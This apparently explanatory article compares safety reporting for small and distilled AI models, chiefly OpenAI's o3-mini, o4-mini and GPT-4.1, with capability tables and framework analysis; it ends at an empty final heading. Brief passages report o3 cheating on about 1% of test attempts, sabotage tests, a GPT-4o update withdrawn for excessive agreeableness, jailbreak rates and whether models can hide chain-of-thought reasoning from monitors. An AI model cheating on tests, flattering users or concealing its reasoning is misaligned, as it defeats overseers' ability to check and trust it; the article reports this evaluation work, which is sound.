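# Safety Documentation for Smaller, Cheaper and Distilled AI Models

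## What smaller variants are and what their safety documents contain

AI developers sell most of their leading language models in several sizes. The flagship is a developer's most capable model at a given time. A smaller variant is a faster or cheaper member of the same family, usually with a name such as mini, nano, Flash or Haiku. Developers normally publish a safety report with a flagship, describing how they tested it and what they found, but they have no common practice for smaller variants. In April 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-4.1, a family of three models cheaper than GPT-4.5, the model they replaced, without a safety report. TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025) quotes a company spokesperson as saying that "GPT-4.1 is not a frontier model." In October 2025 Anthropic published a full safety report for its new small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, although the introduction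 to that report, Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), also describes the model as "not a frontier model".

A frontier model is, roughly, one of the most capable AI models. Several laws define the term in their own ways, and a developer's usage may not match them. The two companies described their models in the same words but drew different conclusions. Whether a small model needs its own report or can be covered by a larger model's test results depends on how much it inherits from the larger one and what the report is meant to establish.

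### How developers make a smaller model

A model's size is its number of parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model with fewer parameters does less arithmetic for each word of output, so its answers are cheaper and faster. A developer can train a small model separately, cut down a large one (pruning), use a large model to train a small one (distillation), or combine these methods.

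In separate training, the developer trains a network with fewer parameters in the same stages as a flagship. Pretraining teaches the network to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse dangerous requests. The developer does not use the flagship itself to make the small model, although the two may share data and methods.

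Pruning shrinks a finished large model by deleting parts of it. The developer estimates how much each part contributes, for instance by removing it and measuring how much the model's predictions worsen, then deletes the parts that contribute least. These can be single weights, but deleting scattered weights saves little time on ordinary chips, so developers who want speed tend to remove whole layers or other large blocks. Pruning damages the model, but further training, often to imitate the original model, repairs much of the damage.

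Distillation needs a little mathematics. A language model works on tokens, the words and word fragments that make up its vocabulary. At each position in a text it computes a score zᵢ for every token i that might come next, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature. It equals 1 in the plain case, and a higher value flattens the distribution. To distil, the developer runs a text through the large "teacher" model and records its probabilities pᵢ, then runs the same text through the small "student" model to get the student's probabilities qᵢ. The loss measures how far apart the two are:

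L = −Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ

The developer adjusts the student's parameters to lower L, keeps the teacher fixed, and repeats this over many positions. L is lowest when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is" and there are only three possible next tokens. The teacher gives Canberra 0.80, Sydney 0.15 and Melbourne 0.05, while the student gives them 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. The loss is then about 0.70 (with natural logarithms), and the student could lower it to about 0.61 at best. Ordinary training on the same sentence would use only the correct token, Canberra. The teacher's probabilities also show that Sydney is a more natural mistake than Melbourne. At T = 2 the teacher's figures become roughly 0.59, 0.26 and 0.15, so the wrong answers count for more in training. Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean, who gave the method its standard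 form in 2015, combined this loss with the ordinary one in a weighted average. They multiplied the distillation part by T² because its gradients otherwise shrink as the temperature rises.

There is a simpler method, which uses only text. The developer collects prompts, has the teacher write answers, perhaps throws out the bad ones, and trains the student on the rest as though they were any other text. For a prompt x and an answer made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, the loss is

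L = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The student now gets one token at each position instead of the teacher's whole distribution, so it learns less from each example. But the two models can have different vocabularies, and the student's developer needs no access to the teacher's internals. A company can distil a competitor's model this way if it can buy enough answers. With either method, the student learns from the teacher's output on a chosen set of texts, so if no prompt in the set asks for anything dangerous, the student has few refusals to copy.

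Outsiders can rarely tell which method a developer used to make a smaller model. OpenAI disclosed neither parameter counts nor training methods for the GPT-4.1 family, according to the DeepLearning.AI article *OpenAI Launches Cost-Effective Alternatives*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* (2025) includes the sentence "Gemini 3 Flash is based on Gemini 3 Pro" under three headings without giving a method, and the phrase could describe pruning, distillation or further training of the same network. Anthropic lists "data we generated internally" among Haiku 4.5's training material but doesn't indicate whether a larger Claude model wrote it. Because a pruned model keeps many of the flagship's weights while a separately trained one keeps none, a reader who doesn't know which kind a small model is has little basis for judging how far the flagship's results apply to it.

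### The documents

OpenAI and Anthropic call their safety reports system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a larger model than Haiku, covers tests of the model's safeguards, safety when working autonomously, cybersecurity skills, and alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developer intended. The alignment tests include unusual and extreme scenarios. OpenAI's card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model, is organised around disallowed content, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules) and hallucinations, and also includes a scorecard of dangerous capabilities.

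Google's model cards are shorter. The one for Gemini 3 Flash is five pages long, and nine of its entries either just point to the Gemini 3 Pro card or end by pointing to it. The rest is a description of the model, benchmark scores, a few safety results and a paragraph on dangerous capabilities. The card gives automated safety results only as changes from an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. For example, it reports a change of 3.1 percentage points in the text safety measure but not either model's score. Google puts its detailed evidence on dangerous capabilities in a separate framework report, which gives a model's results under the company's Frontier Safety Framework for each area of risk. For Gemini 3 Flash, Google relied on the Gemini 3 Pro framework report.

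Two newer kinds of document overlap with these. Since February 2026 Anthropic has also committed to Risk Reports, which cover all its publicly deployed models together. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), these reports appear every three to six months, whereas system cards accompany each release. The company expects to analyse similar models as a group and justify the grouping. OpenAI writes a Safety and Security Model Report for each model that falls under Californian or European law. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, it also publishes details of those assessments "in system cards or in other reporting" at launch, so it can use a format other than a system card.

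The companies' own promises partly explain the contrast between GPT-4.1 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required every model to meet at least a baseline standard, ASL-2 (AI Safety Level 2), which included publishing a model card. This applied to Haiku 4.5 whether or not it counted as a frontier model. OpenAI promised less in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which it updated the day after it launched GPT-4.1. The framework committed the company to releasing test results for "major deployments" but did not define the term.

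### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

The contents of these documents fall into three kinds, and much of the disagreement about small models comes from running them together.

Tests of dangerous capability measure what a model could do on its own or for someone determined to misuse it, such as breaking into a well-defended network or helping a novice make a pathogen. For these tests, OpenAI tries to estimate the most an attacker could get out of the model. It uses the highest settings, the best available supporting software, and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. If it intends to publish the weights, it may also fine-tune the model first, as an attacker would. By design, the results don't show how the released model responds to a dangerous request.

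Behavioural tests measure how often the model refuses harmful requests, how often it mistakenly refuses harmless ones, how well it resists jailbreaks, how honest it is, and whether it deceives or sabotages when it works unsupervised. Testers run them on the released model or a version close to it, because behaviour depends heavily on post-training and can shift between versions.

Descriptions of safeguards cover protections outside the model, including filters on questions and answers, account monitoring, access restrictions and security against theft of the weights. Several models can share the same safeguards. Anthropic states on its Transparency Hub that it deployed Claude Sonnet 5.5 with the same chemical and biological misuse protections as Claude Opus 5, a model from its larger class. But when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filters and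 can also train it to stop refusing requests.

A small model can differ from its flagship in capability, behaviour and safeguards independently. It may be less capable yet refuse less often, if its post-training was less thorough, or it may match the flagship in both respects but have weaker filters. *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5* reports that the model misbehaved significantly less often in automated alignment tests than two larger Claude models, and that its lower capability allowed Anthropic to release it with lighter protections than theirs. This is one developer's measure on one model, so it does not show that small models are generally better behaved, but it does show that behaviour need not follow size. Capability and behaviour are probably not fully independent, since a weaker model may fail to recognise a disguised harmful request that a stronger one would catch.

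### Capability thresholds

Developers decide which safeguards a model needs by comparing its capability results with capability thresholds they set in advance. Each threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which the developer's framework calls for stronger safeguards.

In 2025, models that reached Anthropic's thresholds came under a standard called ASL-3, which had tighter controls on misuse and on theft of the weights. The weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then deploy chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A new model needed the full set of tests only if it was "notably more capable" than the last one Anthropic had tested comprehensively; otherwise, the policy required no further testing. A model met that standard if its performance on automated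 tests in risky areas corresponded to at least a fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure that combines training compute with improvements in method), or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out capability had accumulated. Anthropic (2026) describes the February 2026 version of the policy as a comprehensive rewrite. The company now asks for a reasoned case for safety at each threshold instead of assigning numbered levels.

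When a developer expects a model to fall well short of a threshold, it may run only rule-out evaluations, which test the model on tasks easier than the dangerous ones. If the model fails, the developer can reasonably conclude that it cannot do the dangerous tasks either. Success is inconclusive, and OpenAI acknowledges that passing such tests "does not establish that the threshold has actually been reached". The method takes few resources and suits small models, provided that the tests are sensitive enough and the testers try hard enough to get the model's best performance.

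Google calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels and sets an alert threshold below each one. The alert threshold is meant to give warning before a model could reach the critical level unnoticed between two assessments. When a model crosses it, Google must look more closely and draw up a response, though the model may not have reached the critical level. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) adds Tracked Capability Levels for harms that are significant but less than severe. Google runs a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For later versions, it begins with a lighter check for material changes in capability, based on the model's provenance, size, input and output types, and benchmark scores. It may apply the same check to non-frontier models.

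OpenAI's framework sets two thresholds, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Until April 2025, OpenAI rated models on a four-step scale that also included Low and Medium, and the o3-mini card uses those ratings. A model at High needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, but distilled models only when they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". According to a footnote, if OpenAI distils, fine-tunes or quantizes (stores at lower numerical precision) a model below High, the resulting model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures.

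The footnote's exemption is reasonable when the teacher is harmless, since its student is unlikely to be dangerous. But the exemption does not apply when the teacher is at High or above, and OpenAI's strongest models have since reached that range. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed its Astra model at Critical for cybersecurity, its first model at that level, so a smaller model distilled from Astra would not be exempt. The footnote's wording may change, since OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

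## o3-mini: a small model with a full system card

OpenAI released o3-mini on 31 January 2025 with its own 37-page system card. It was the smaller version of o3 and part of a line of reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases o3-mini reasoning model following DeepSeek frenzy* (2025), OpenAI had not yet released o3 itself for broad use. The broad release of o3 followed on 16 April.

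The larger reasoning model on sale in January was o1, from the previous generation. McKay reports in *OpenAI Releases o3-Mini* that o3-mini cost 93% less per token than o1, and OpenAI (2025) announced it as the first reasoning model available to free ChatGPT users. o3-mini was therefore likely to reach many people who had never used o1.

OpenAI had documented a small reasoning model once before, in the September 2024 *o1 system card*, which covered o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the smaller o1-mini. OpenAI rated both models Medium overall, with Medium for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and Low for cybersecurity and model autonomy. Two outside organisations tested both models. METR, a nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, found neither better at autonomous tasks than the best public model. Apollo Research,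 which studies deception by AI systems, found o1-mini weaker than o1-preview at reasoning about its own situation and at exploiting other people's false beliefs. In December, OpenAI (2024) gave the full o1 the same ratings. These results gave no sign that a small model could rate higher than a large one.

### A higher rating than the larger model

o3-mini was Medium overall and Medium for persuasion, CBRN and model autonomy, with Low for cybersecurity. Model autonomy meant the ability to acquire resources, copy itself out of its developer's control, or improve AI systems. OpenAI identified o3-mini as its first model to reach Medium in that category. The following month it released GPT-4.5, which OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 system card* describes as "our largest and most knowledgeable model yet", with a Low for autonomy. Medium was also the highest rating at which OpenAI's rules allowed a release, so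 o3-mini had no room left in three of the four categories.

The autonomy rating was based mainly on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from open-source software projects. The model receives the code and the report, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. On the 477 tasks OpenAI ran, o3-mini solved 61% with an internal tool that let it edit files and debug step by step. With Agentless, a public program without these tools, o3-mini solved 39% and o1 solved 48%.

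So the smaller model did worse under the same conditions. Its lead came from a setup OpenAI did not run o1 in, because o1 could not use tools for running code or editing files. OpenAI was right to count the higher figure, since it was trying to find the most the model could do, and skill with tools is part of a model's ability to act alone. But the gap between the two ratings reflects tool use at least as much as any general superiority. The 61% also came from a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) slightly different from the one OpenAI launched.

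o3-mini also did well on questions from OpenAI's hiring interviews for research engineers. It solved 92% of 18 coding problems on the first attempt, better than the o1 family, and matched o1 on 97 multiple-choice questions. But these problems take a person about an hour, and OpenAI cautioned that success on them may not carry over to research projects lasting months.

OpenAI stopped short of a High rating because o3-mini did poorly on more realistic research work. On OpenAI PRs, a test of whether a model can reproduce code changes made by OpenAI employees, it scored 0%. This is weak evidence that the model lacked the ability, because OpenAI suspected that it was mostly failing to call its tools in the right format. It kept trying to use a tool that did not exist, despite repeated correction. Less than three months later, its successor, o4-mini, scored 39% on the same test. MLE-bench, a set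 of 75 machine-learning competitions, provided stronger evidence for the decision. With ten attempts at each, o1-preview earned at least a bronze medal in 37% of the competitions, and o3-mini trailed it by more than ten percentage points.

In the other risk categories the smaller model was ahead on some tests and behind on others:

| Test | o3-mini | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, Agentless | 39% | 48% |
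| SWE-bench Verified, internal tools | 61% | not run |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 21% | 13% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 21% | 13% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 53% | 59% |
| Errors in laboratory protocols (BioLP-Bench) | about 38% | 33–34% |
| Talking another model into a payment, before safety training | 79% | 24% |
| Successful jailbreaks in a public contest | 3.6% | 1.9% |

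The hacking figures are based on twelve attempts per challenge. In the payment test, the model played a con artist and tried to get money out of GPT-4o. OpenAI treated that test as background and rated both models Medium for persuasion, since neither wrote more persuasively than the best human writers.

Some of o1's figures may be too low. In *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thezvi argued that OpenAI had largely not tested the finished model for the December card, and OpenAI described the version it used as near-final. That version solved 40.9% of the SWE-bench tasks, while OpenAI reported 48% for o1 in January. The hacking scores for o1 also come from the December card, and OpenAI had since repaired or replaced a few of the challenges, so a lead of eight points on that test is less certain than it looks.

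### What OpenAI tested and what it left out

OpenAI tested a "pre-mitigation" version of o3-mini, trained to help even with unsafe requests, and a "post-mitigation" version with the released product's safety training. Its Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that recommends ratings, gave both versions the same ratings out of caution.

The evaluation on nuclear and radiological weapons illustrates the difference. Ten experts held 123 conversations with the pre-mitigation model and rated how much help it gave. They initially rated 54 conversations Medium, 61 Low and eight High, but further reviewers lowered all eight High ratings. When OpenAI gave the prompts from those eight conversations to the post-mitigation model, the model mostly refused, and all its responses were rated Low.

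OpenAI rated o3-mini Medium risk in biology because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat. Seven biologists who used the pre-mitigation model for a week all found it significantly more useful than the internet alone, although the model sometimes invented details. OpenAI judged that o3-mini could not enable non-experts to make a biological weapon, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skill.

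External red teamers, outsiders who try to provoke harmful output, compared unlabelled answers from GPT-4o, o1 and o3-mini. They rated o3-mini and o1 about equally safe, preferring o3-mini in 50 to 52% of comparisons depending on who did the rating. In the jailbreak contest that OpenAI ran with the security company Gray Swan, attackers succeeded against o3-mini about twice as often as against o1, though seldom against either. OpenAI ran both exercises on a near-final checkpoint and argued that the later changes were too small to affect its conclusions.

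In its launch announcement, OpenAI said it had assessed o3-mini with "the same approach" as o1, but the o3-mini card leaves out several things that o1's card contains. It has no results from METR or Apollo and no equivalent of OpenAI's search for deception in o1-preview's chains of thought. The only red-teaming organisation it credits is Gray Swan. It also lists a study of whether the model could help experts design new chemical or biological weapons, but gives no result. For o1, specialists worked through 34 such scenarios and rated 22 Medium and 12 Low.

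METR's absence matters most because the group specialises in autonomous capability, the one category in which o3-mini was rated above every earlier OpenAI model. METR had tested o1-mini only a few months before. o3-mini therefore had a full system card but lacked the outside test most relevant to its new rating.

Even so, OpenAI could not have referred readers to a larger sibling's card instead of publishing this one, because it had not published a card for o3. The nearest substitute was the o1 card, and anyone who relied on it would have rated o3-mini Low for autonomy. But o1 was an older model, so this case does not show that a small model can outscore a flagship of its own generation.

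### o3 and o4-mini in one card

OpenAI published a direct comparison of that kind on 16 April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini with a joint system card, in the same week that it launched GPT-4.1 without one. This was its first card under the revised Preparedness Framework, which no longer had a category for persuasion. OpenAI (2025) concluded that neither model reached High in any category. The results below are for both sizes:

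| Test | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges, high-school level | 89% | 80% |
| Hacking challenges, university level | 68% | 55% |
| Hacking challenges, professional level | 59% | 41% |
| Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities (Pattern Labs) | 29% | 34% |
| Simulated network attacks (Pattern Labs) | 29% | 25% |
| Length of task completed half the time (METR) | about 1 h 30 min | about 1 h 15 min |
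| Reproducing OpenAI employees' code changes | 44% | 39% |
| Replicating research papers (PaperBench) | 18% | 24% |
| Short factual questions answered correctly (SimpleQA) | 49% | 20% |
| Questions about people answered correctly (PersonQA) | 59% | 36% |
| Hallucination rate on PersonQA | 33% | 48% |

On OpenAI's hacking challenges, o3 clearly outperformed o4-mini, and its lead grew with difficulty. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found a much smaller gap between the two models. Both averaged 51% on evading detection. o3 solved more of the easy challenges (16 of 19, against 14), o4-mini solved more of the medium ones (9 of 13, against 7), and neither solved any of the four hard ones. With so few challenges, chance could easily account for those differences.

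OpenAI also built two practice networks and asked each model to break in and complete an attack. Neither model succeeded unaided or with a rough plan, but both usually did once OpenAI supplied part of the solution as code. For cybersecurity, then, o3's results would have given a reader the right rating for o4-mini, and on most tests they would have safely overestimated its ability.

The difference between the two sizes is less clear in the biology results, partly because OpenAI presents most of the scores in charts and describes them only against human baselines. Versions of both models without refusals scored above 20% on each of the five stages of making a biological weapon, from choosing an agent to releasing it. OpenAI considered that test close to saturation, so it would no longer show much difference between them. On virology troubleshooting, both beat the human average of 40%. On repairing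 faulty laboratory protocols, both fell short of the experts' consensus score of 54%, and only a version of o3 with web access and no refusals beat the median expert's 42%. OpenAI warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, so a modest difference between sizes could put two models on opposite sides of that threshold.

PaperBench is the main exception to o3's lead. It tests whether a model can replicate 20 recent machine-learning papers from scratch, including the code and experiments, and OpenAI uses it to judge progress towards AI that improves itself. o4-mini scored highest of the models compared, one point above o1 and six above o3. The gap with o3 is small for a test of 20 papers, but a developer that tested only o3 would have had no reason to suspect that the smaller model might do better.

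The largest gap is in factual recall. OpenAI expected this, since smaller models have less room for knowledge about the world and "tend to hallucinate more". But size alone does not determine how a model behaves when it lacks an answer. o3-mini answered only 21.7% of the PersonQA questions correctly, fewer than o4-mini, yet its hallucination rate was 14.8%, less than a third of o4-mini's. OpenAI's figures for o1 on the same test changed only modestly between system cards, so a change in the test is unlikely to explain o4-mini's higher rate. A reader could not have predicted that rate from the results for o3-mini or o3.

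The two models refused harmful requests at nearly the same rate on OpenAI's harder set, 92% for o3 and 90% for o4-mini. They differed more in whether they followed the right instruction when instructions conflicted. In one test, OpenAI told the model to act as a maths tutor and not reveal an answer, then had a user try to trick it into doing so. When the rule was in the system message, which is supposed to take priority over everything else, o3 withheld the answer 91% of the time and o4-mini 69%. A company building a product on the cheaper model needs o4-mini's figure, which it could not have got from o3's results alone.

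METR and Apollo returned for this card and tested both models, but the published findings are uneven. OpenAI's summary of METR's work reports that o3 cheated on roughly 1% of test attempts but gives no rate for o4-mini. Apollo measured how well each model could sabotage another AI system when told to. On average, o3 scored 0.58 and o4-mini 0.17, although Apollo obtained no results for o3 on some of these tests and made only one attempt on others.

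In April 2026 OpenAI added a section to the online version of the card with tests that it ran on o3 but not on o4-mini. One set measured whether a second model could detect misbehaviour by reading o3's chain of thought. Detection was at least as easy as with o1 wherever OpenAI had results for both. The other set measured how well o3 could follow instructions about what to write in its chain of thought, an ability that could help a model hide its reasoning. o3 succeeded only about 1% of the time when the chains were long. The card does not test whether o4-mini's shorter or simpler reasoning would be as easy to monitor. OpenAI's later family cards kept some of this imbalance. For GPT-5, for example, OpenAI concentrated on the two main models and moved the others' evaluations to an appendix.

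## GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano: released without a system card

On 14 April 2025, two days before it published the joint system card for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI released GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano without a system card. It offered them only through its API, the paid interface that developers use to build models into their own products. The launch post, *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API*, includes benchmark scores, prices and customers' experiences, but no safety section. OpenAI told TechCrunch that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model and that the company planned no separate card for it.

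Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, objected mainly to how the company had changed its policy. In a post quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*, he accepted that people could disagree about whether OpenAI needed to test fine-tuned versions of its models, but he wanted the company to be "clearer about having backed off this previous commitment" to test them. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* lists the GPT-4.1 launch among several OpenAI moves in early 2025 that worried safety experts, along with a reported cut in the time it spent on safety testing.

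In *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the release was fine for practical purposes because it added very little to the risk from models already on sale, but he objected to the precedent. OpenAI had not offered even one sentence saying that it had run its usual tests and found no new risk, so outsiders could only assume that it had. He also pointed out that a faster and cheaper model can in effect create new risks by making some kinds of misuse practical or profitable for the first time.

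### How GPT-4.1 mini compared with GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's main model at the time, and OpenAI presented the new family as an improvement on it. The launch post gives scores for both GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o on 25 measures, and mini is ahead on 20 of them. A selection:

| Test | GPT-4.1 | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 48.1% | 49.6% | 29.4% | 13.1% |
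| Postgraduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 66.3% | 65.0% | 50.3% | 46.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 90.2% | 87.5% | 80.1% | 85.7% |
| General knowledge in many languages | 87.3% | 78.5% | 66.9% | 81.4% |
| Following hard instructions (OpenAI's own test) | 49.1% | 45.1% | 31.6% | 29.2% |
| Maths problems with images (MathVista) | 72.2% | 73.1% | 56.2% | 61.4% |
| Fixing real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 54.6% | 23.6% | not given | 33.2% |
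| Calling software functions (ComplexFuncBench) | 65.5% | 49.3% | 5.7% | 66.5% |
| Airline customer service with tools (Tau-bench) | 49.4% | 36.0% | 14.0% | 42.8% |

OpenAI said GPT-4.1 mini costs 83% less than GPT-4o and cuts latency, the delay before a response, by nearly half. The other prices in the post are consistent with the 83% figure. At a typical mix of input and output, a million tokens cost $1.84 with GPT-4.1, $0.42 with mini and $0.12 with nano. OpenAI described GPT-4.1 as 26% cheaper than GPT-4o, which implies about $2.49 for GPT-4o, roughly six times mini's price.

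The science scores somewhat overstate how well the smaller models do against GPT-4o. OpenAI notes that GPT-4o would have scored about 54% with its newer method of extracting answers. GPT-4.1 mini would then lead by 11 points instead of 19, and GPT-4.1 nano would be slightly behind.

The five tests on which mini scored below GPT-4o are more relevant to safety. They were general knowledge in other languages, SWE-bench Verified and all three tests of function calling, in which the model has to operate other software correctly. Mini was therefore better than GPT-4o at answering questions but worse at acting as an agent, and the hacking and autonomy tests in OpenAI's system cards depend heavily on agentic ability. Using GPT-4o's results in place of mini's would have underestimated mini on maths and probably overestimated it on agentic tasks.

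GPT-4.1 mini also scored close to or above GPT-4.1 on some tests and well below it on another. The research group Epoch AI, whose results Mowshowitz quotes, found GPT-4.1 at 67% and mini at 66% on the science questions, each with a margin of three points, and found mini ahead on two sets of competition maths problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks models, gave both an overall score of 53 and nano 41. On SWE-bench Verified, GPT-4.1 fixed more than twice as many bugs as mini.

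### The reason OpenAI gave

OpenAI said it left out a system card because the GPT-4.1 models, including the full-sized one, were not among the most capable. It did not argue that mini and nano could go without one because they were small versions of a documented model. When CyberScoop asked for clarification, a spokesperson referred to the new Preparedness Framework and to a 2023 post on AI governance, in which OpenAI said it would prioritise testing "only on generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

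OpenAI did not cite model size when it defended releasing GPT-4.1 without a system card. Nor did it treat small models as exempt, since o3-mini and o4-mini both had cards. In August 2025 it included gpt-5-thinking-nano, the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, in the GPT-5 system card. The GPT-4.1 case is therefore a poor precedent for the view that a larger model's card can cover a smaller one. OpenAI did not refer readers to any other model's card for GPT-4.1. Two months later it did so for o3-pro, a version of o3 with longer reasoning time, explaining that the underlying model was the same.

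GPT-4.1 was short of the frontier overall, but not in coding. On the science questions in the launch post, o1 scored 75.7% and o3-mini 77.2%, both well above GPT-4.1, and the two reasoning models were even further ahead on competition maths. On SWE-bench Verified, however, GPT-4.1 scored 54.6%, the highest in OpenAI's table, compared with 49.3% for o3-mini and 41.0% for o1. OpenAI promoted it in the post as "a leading model for coding". The same test had been the main basis for o3-mini's Medium rating for autonomy. That test was run with different tools, so GPT-4.1's score doesn't prove that it deserved a Medium too, but it was a good reason for OpenAI to check and publish the answer.

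The word "overall" in the 2023 post matters because a test of general power would miss a model that leads in one dangerous area but trails in the rest.

OpenAI announced in the GPT-4.1 launch post that it would switch off GPT-4.5 in the API on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 performed as well or better on many key capabilities at a much lower price. GPT-4.5 had a system card, so developers who followed OpenAI's advice to switch moved to a model that lacked one.

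### What the Preparedness Framework required

Version 2 of the framework is dated 15 April 2025, the day after the launch, so OpenAI was defending the release with a text that it had not yet published when it released the models. Section 3.2, headed "Testing scope", applies the framework to any new or updated deployment with "a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold", unless an existing Safeguards Report (an internal account of the protections against a particular risk) already deals with the danger. OpenAI gives four examples:

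- every frontier model that it plans to release, such as o1 or o3
- any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company
- an existing model whose conditions of use change so much that the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply, for instance because OpenAI allows fine-tuning or releases the weights
- "incremental updates or distilled models with unexpectedly significant increases in capability"

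In ambiguous cases the Safety Advisory Group decides.

Nothing in this section depends on a model's size. A small model is in scope if OpenAI considers it a frontier model, or if it is distilled and turns out much stronger than expected. OpenAI has not disclosed how it trained mini and nano, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rule on distilled models was relevant to them. The word "unexpectedly" gives OpenAI further discretion because, read literally, it excludes a distilled model whose very large gain OpenAI had forecast. And OpenAI can notice an unexpected gain only if it measures the model somehow, although ordinary benchmarks like those in the launch post may be enough.

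Section 3.2 of the framework covers testing and does not require publication. Every model within its scope goes through automated evaluations before release, and OpenAI compiles the results into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. For "major deployments", OpenAI promises in section 5.2 to publish the scope of its testing, the results in each risk category and its reasons for going ahead. It could therefore test a model in full and publish nothing if it did not consider the deployment major. The spokesperson, however, cited the testing scope, which suggested the stronger claim that GPT-4.1 did not need the framework's tests at all.

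This was probably right about the High threshold. OpenAI stated in the same framework that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks. Even o3, which is stronger than GPT-4.1 in most respects, was below High in every category. Some outsiders guessed that o3 was simply GPT-4.1 with reasoning added. If so, o3's results would be a natural upper limit for GPT-4.1's, but Mowshowitz doubted a simple version of this theory and OpenAI has not confirmed it.

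The framework is a weaker defence for behaviour, which can worsen without any gain in capability. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record two examples from the same spring. On 29 April the company withdrew a recent update to GPT-4o because it had made the model excessively agreeable. In June it withdrew a new version of o4-mini after less than a week. The new version was meant only to improve the length of the model's answers, but OpenAI's automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content. Both were incremental updates and neither came near a capability threshold, so the framework's testing scope gave OpenAI no reason to examine them beforehand.

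### GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT and the Safety Evaluations Hub

GPT-4.1 was at first a product for developers, but on 14 May OpenAI added it to ChatGPT for paying users and replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for everyone. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* (2025) describes mini as the new default for all users. According to OpenAI's own notes, however, free users still started with GPT-4o, and ChatGPT switched them to mini when they reached their usage limit. Nano remained available only through the API. OpenAI retired GPT-4.1 and mini from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change the API at that time.

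Within a month of the launch, free users were getting a model with no system card whenever their allowance ran out. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini had gone through "standard safety evaluations" and referred readers to the Safety Evaluations Hub, a web page it opened the same day.

OpenAI's *Safety evaluations hub* (2025) covers four kinds of test: requests for disallowed content, jailbreaks, hallucinations and conflicts between instructions. VentureBeat reported the scores for GPT-4.1, and eWeek's *How OpenAI Says Its New Safety Hub* (2025) gives the range across all the models that OpenAI listed. A higher score is better in each row:

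| Test | GPT-4.1 | Range on the hub |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks written by people | 0.96 | 0.90–1.00 |
| Jailbreaks from research (StrongReject) | 0.23 | 0.23–0.85 |
| Following the system message over the user | 0.71 | 0.50–0.85 |
| Short factual questions answered correctly (SimpleQA) | 0.40 | 0.09–0.59 |
| Questions about people answered correctly (PersonQA) | 0.63 | 0.17–0.70 |

GPT-4.1 also scored 0.99 for avoiding unsafe answers to ordinary harmful requests, like most of the other models, and 0.86 on a harder set.

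GPT-4.1's StrongReject score of 0.23 was the lowest on the hub. For each harmful request, testers try many known jailbreak techniques, and the score counts only the 10% that work best against the model. A score of 0.23 means, roughly, that GPT-4.1 responded safely to fewer than a quarter of these attacks. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini did better, according to VentureBeat. Companies building products on GPT-4.1 would have wanted to know about this weakness in April, but OpenAI published the score a month late.

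In its release notes, OpenAI directs readers to the hub for both GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, but VentureBeat gives no score for mini in its account of the results and says only that the model's safety standards are similar. OpenAI does not claim any safety evaluation for nano in the release notes.

The hub did not replace a system card. None of its four kinds of test measures whether a model could help with weapons or hacking. OpenAI described the results as a subset and a "snapshot", and advised readers to consider them alongside its system cards and Preparedness Framework assessments, but it had published neither for GPT-4.1. Engadget's *OpenAI promises greater transparency on model hallucinations and harmful content* (2025) pointed out that OpenAI both ran the tests and chose which results to share.

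### What outsiders measured

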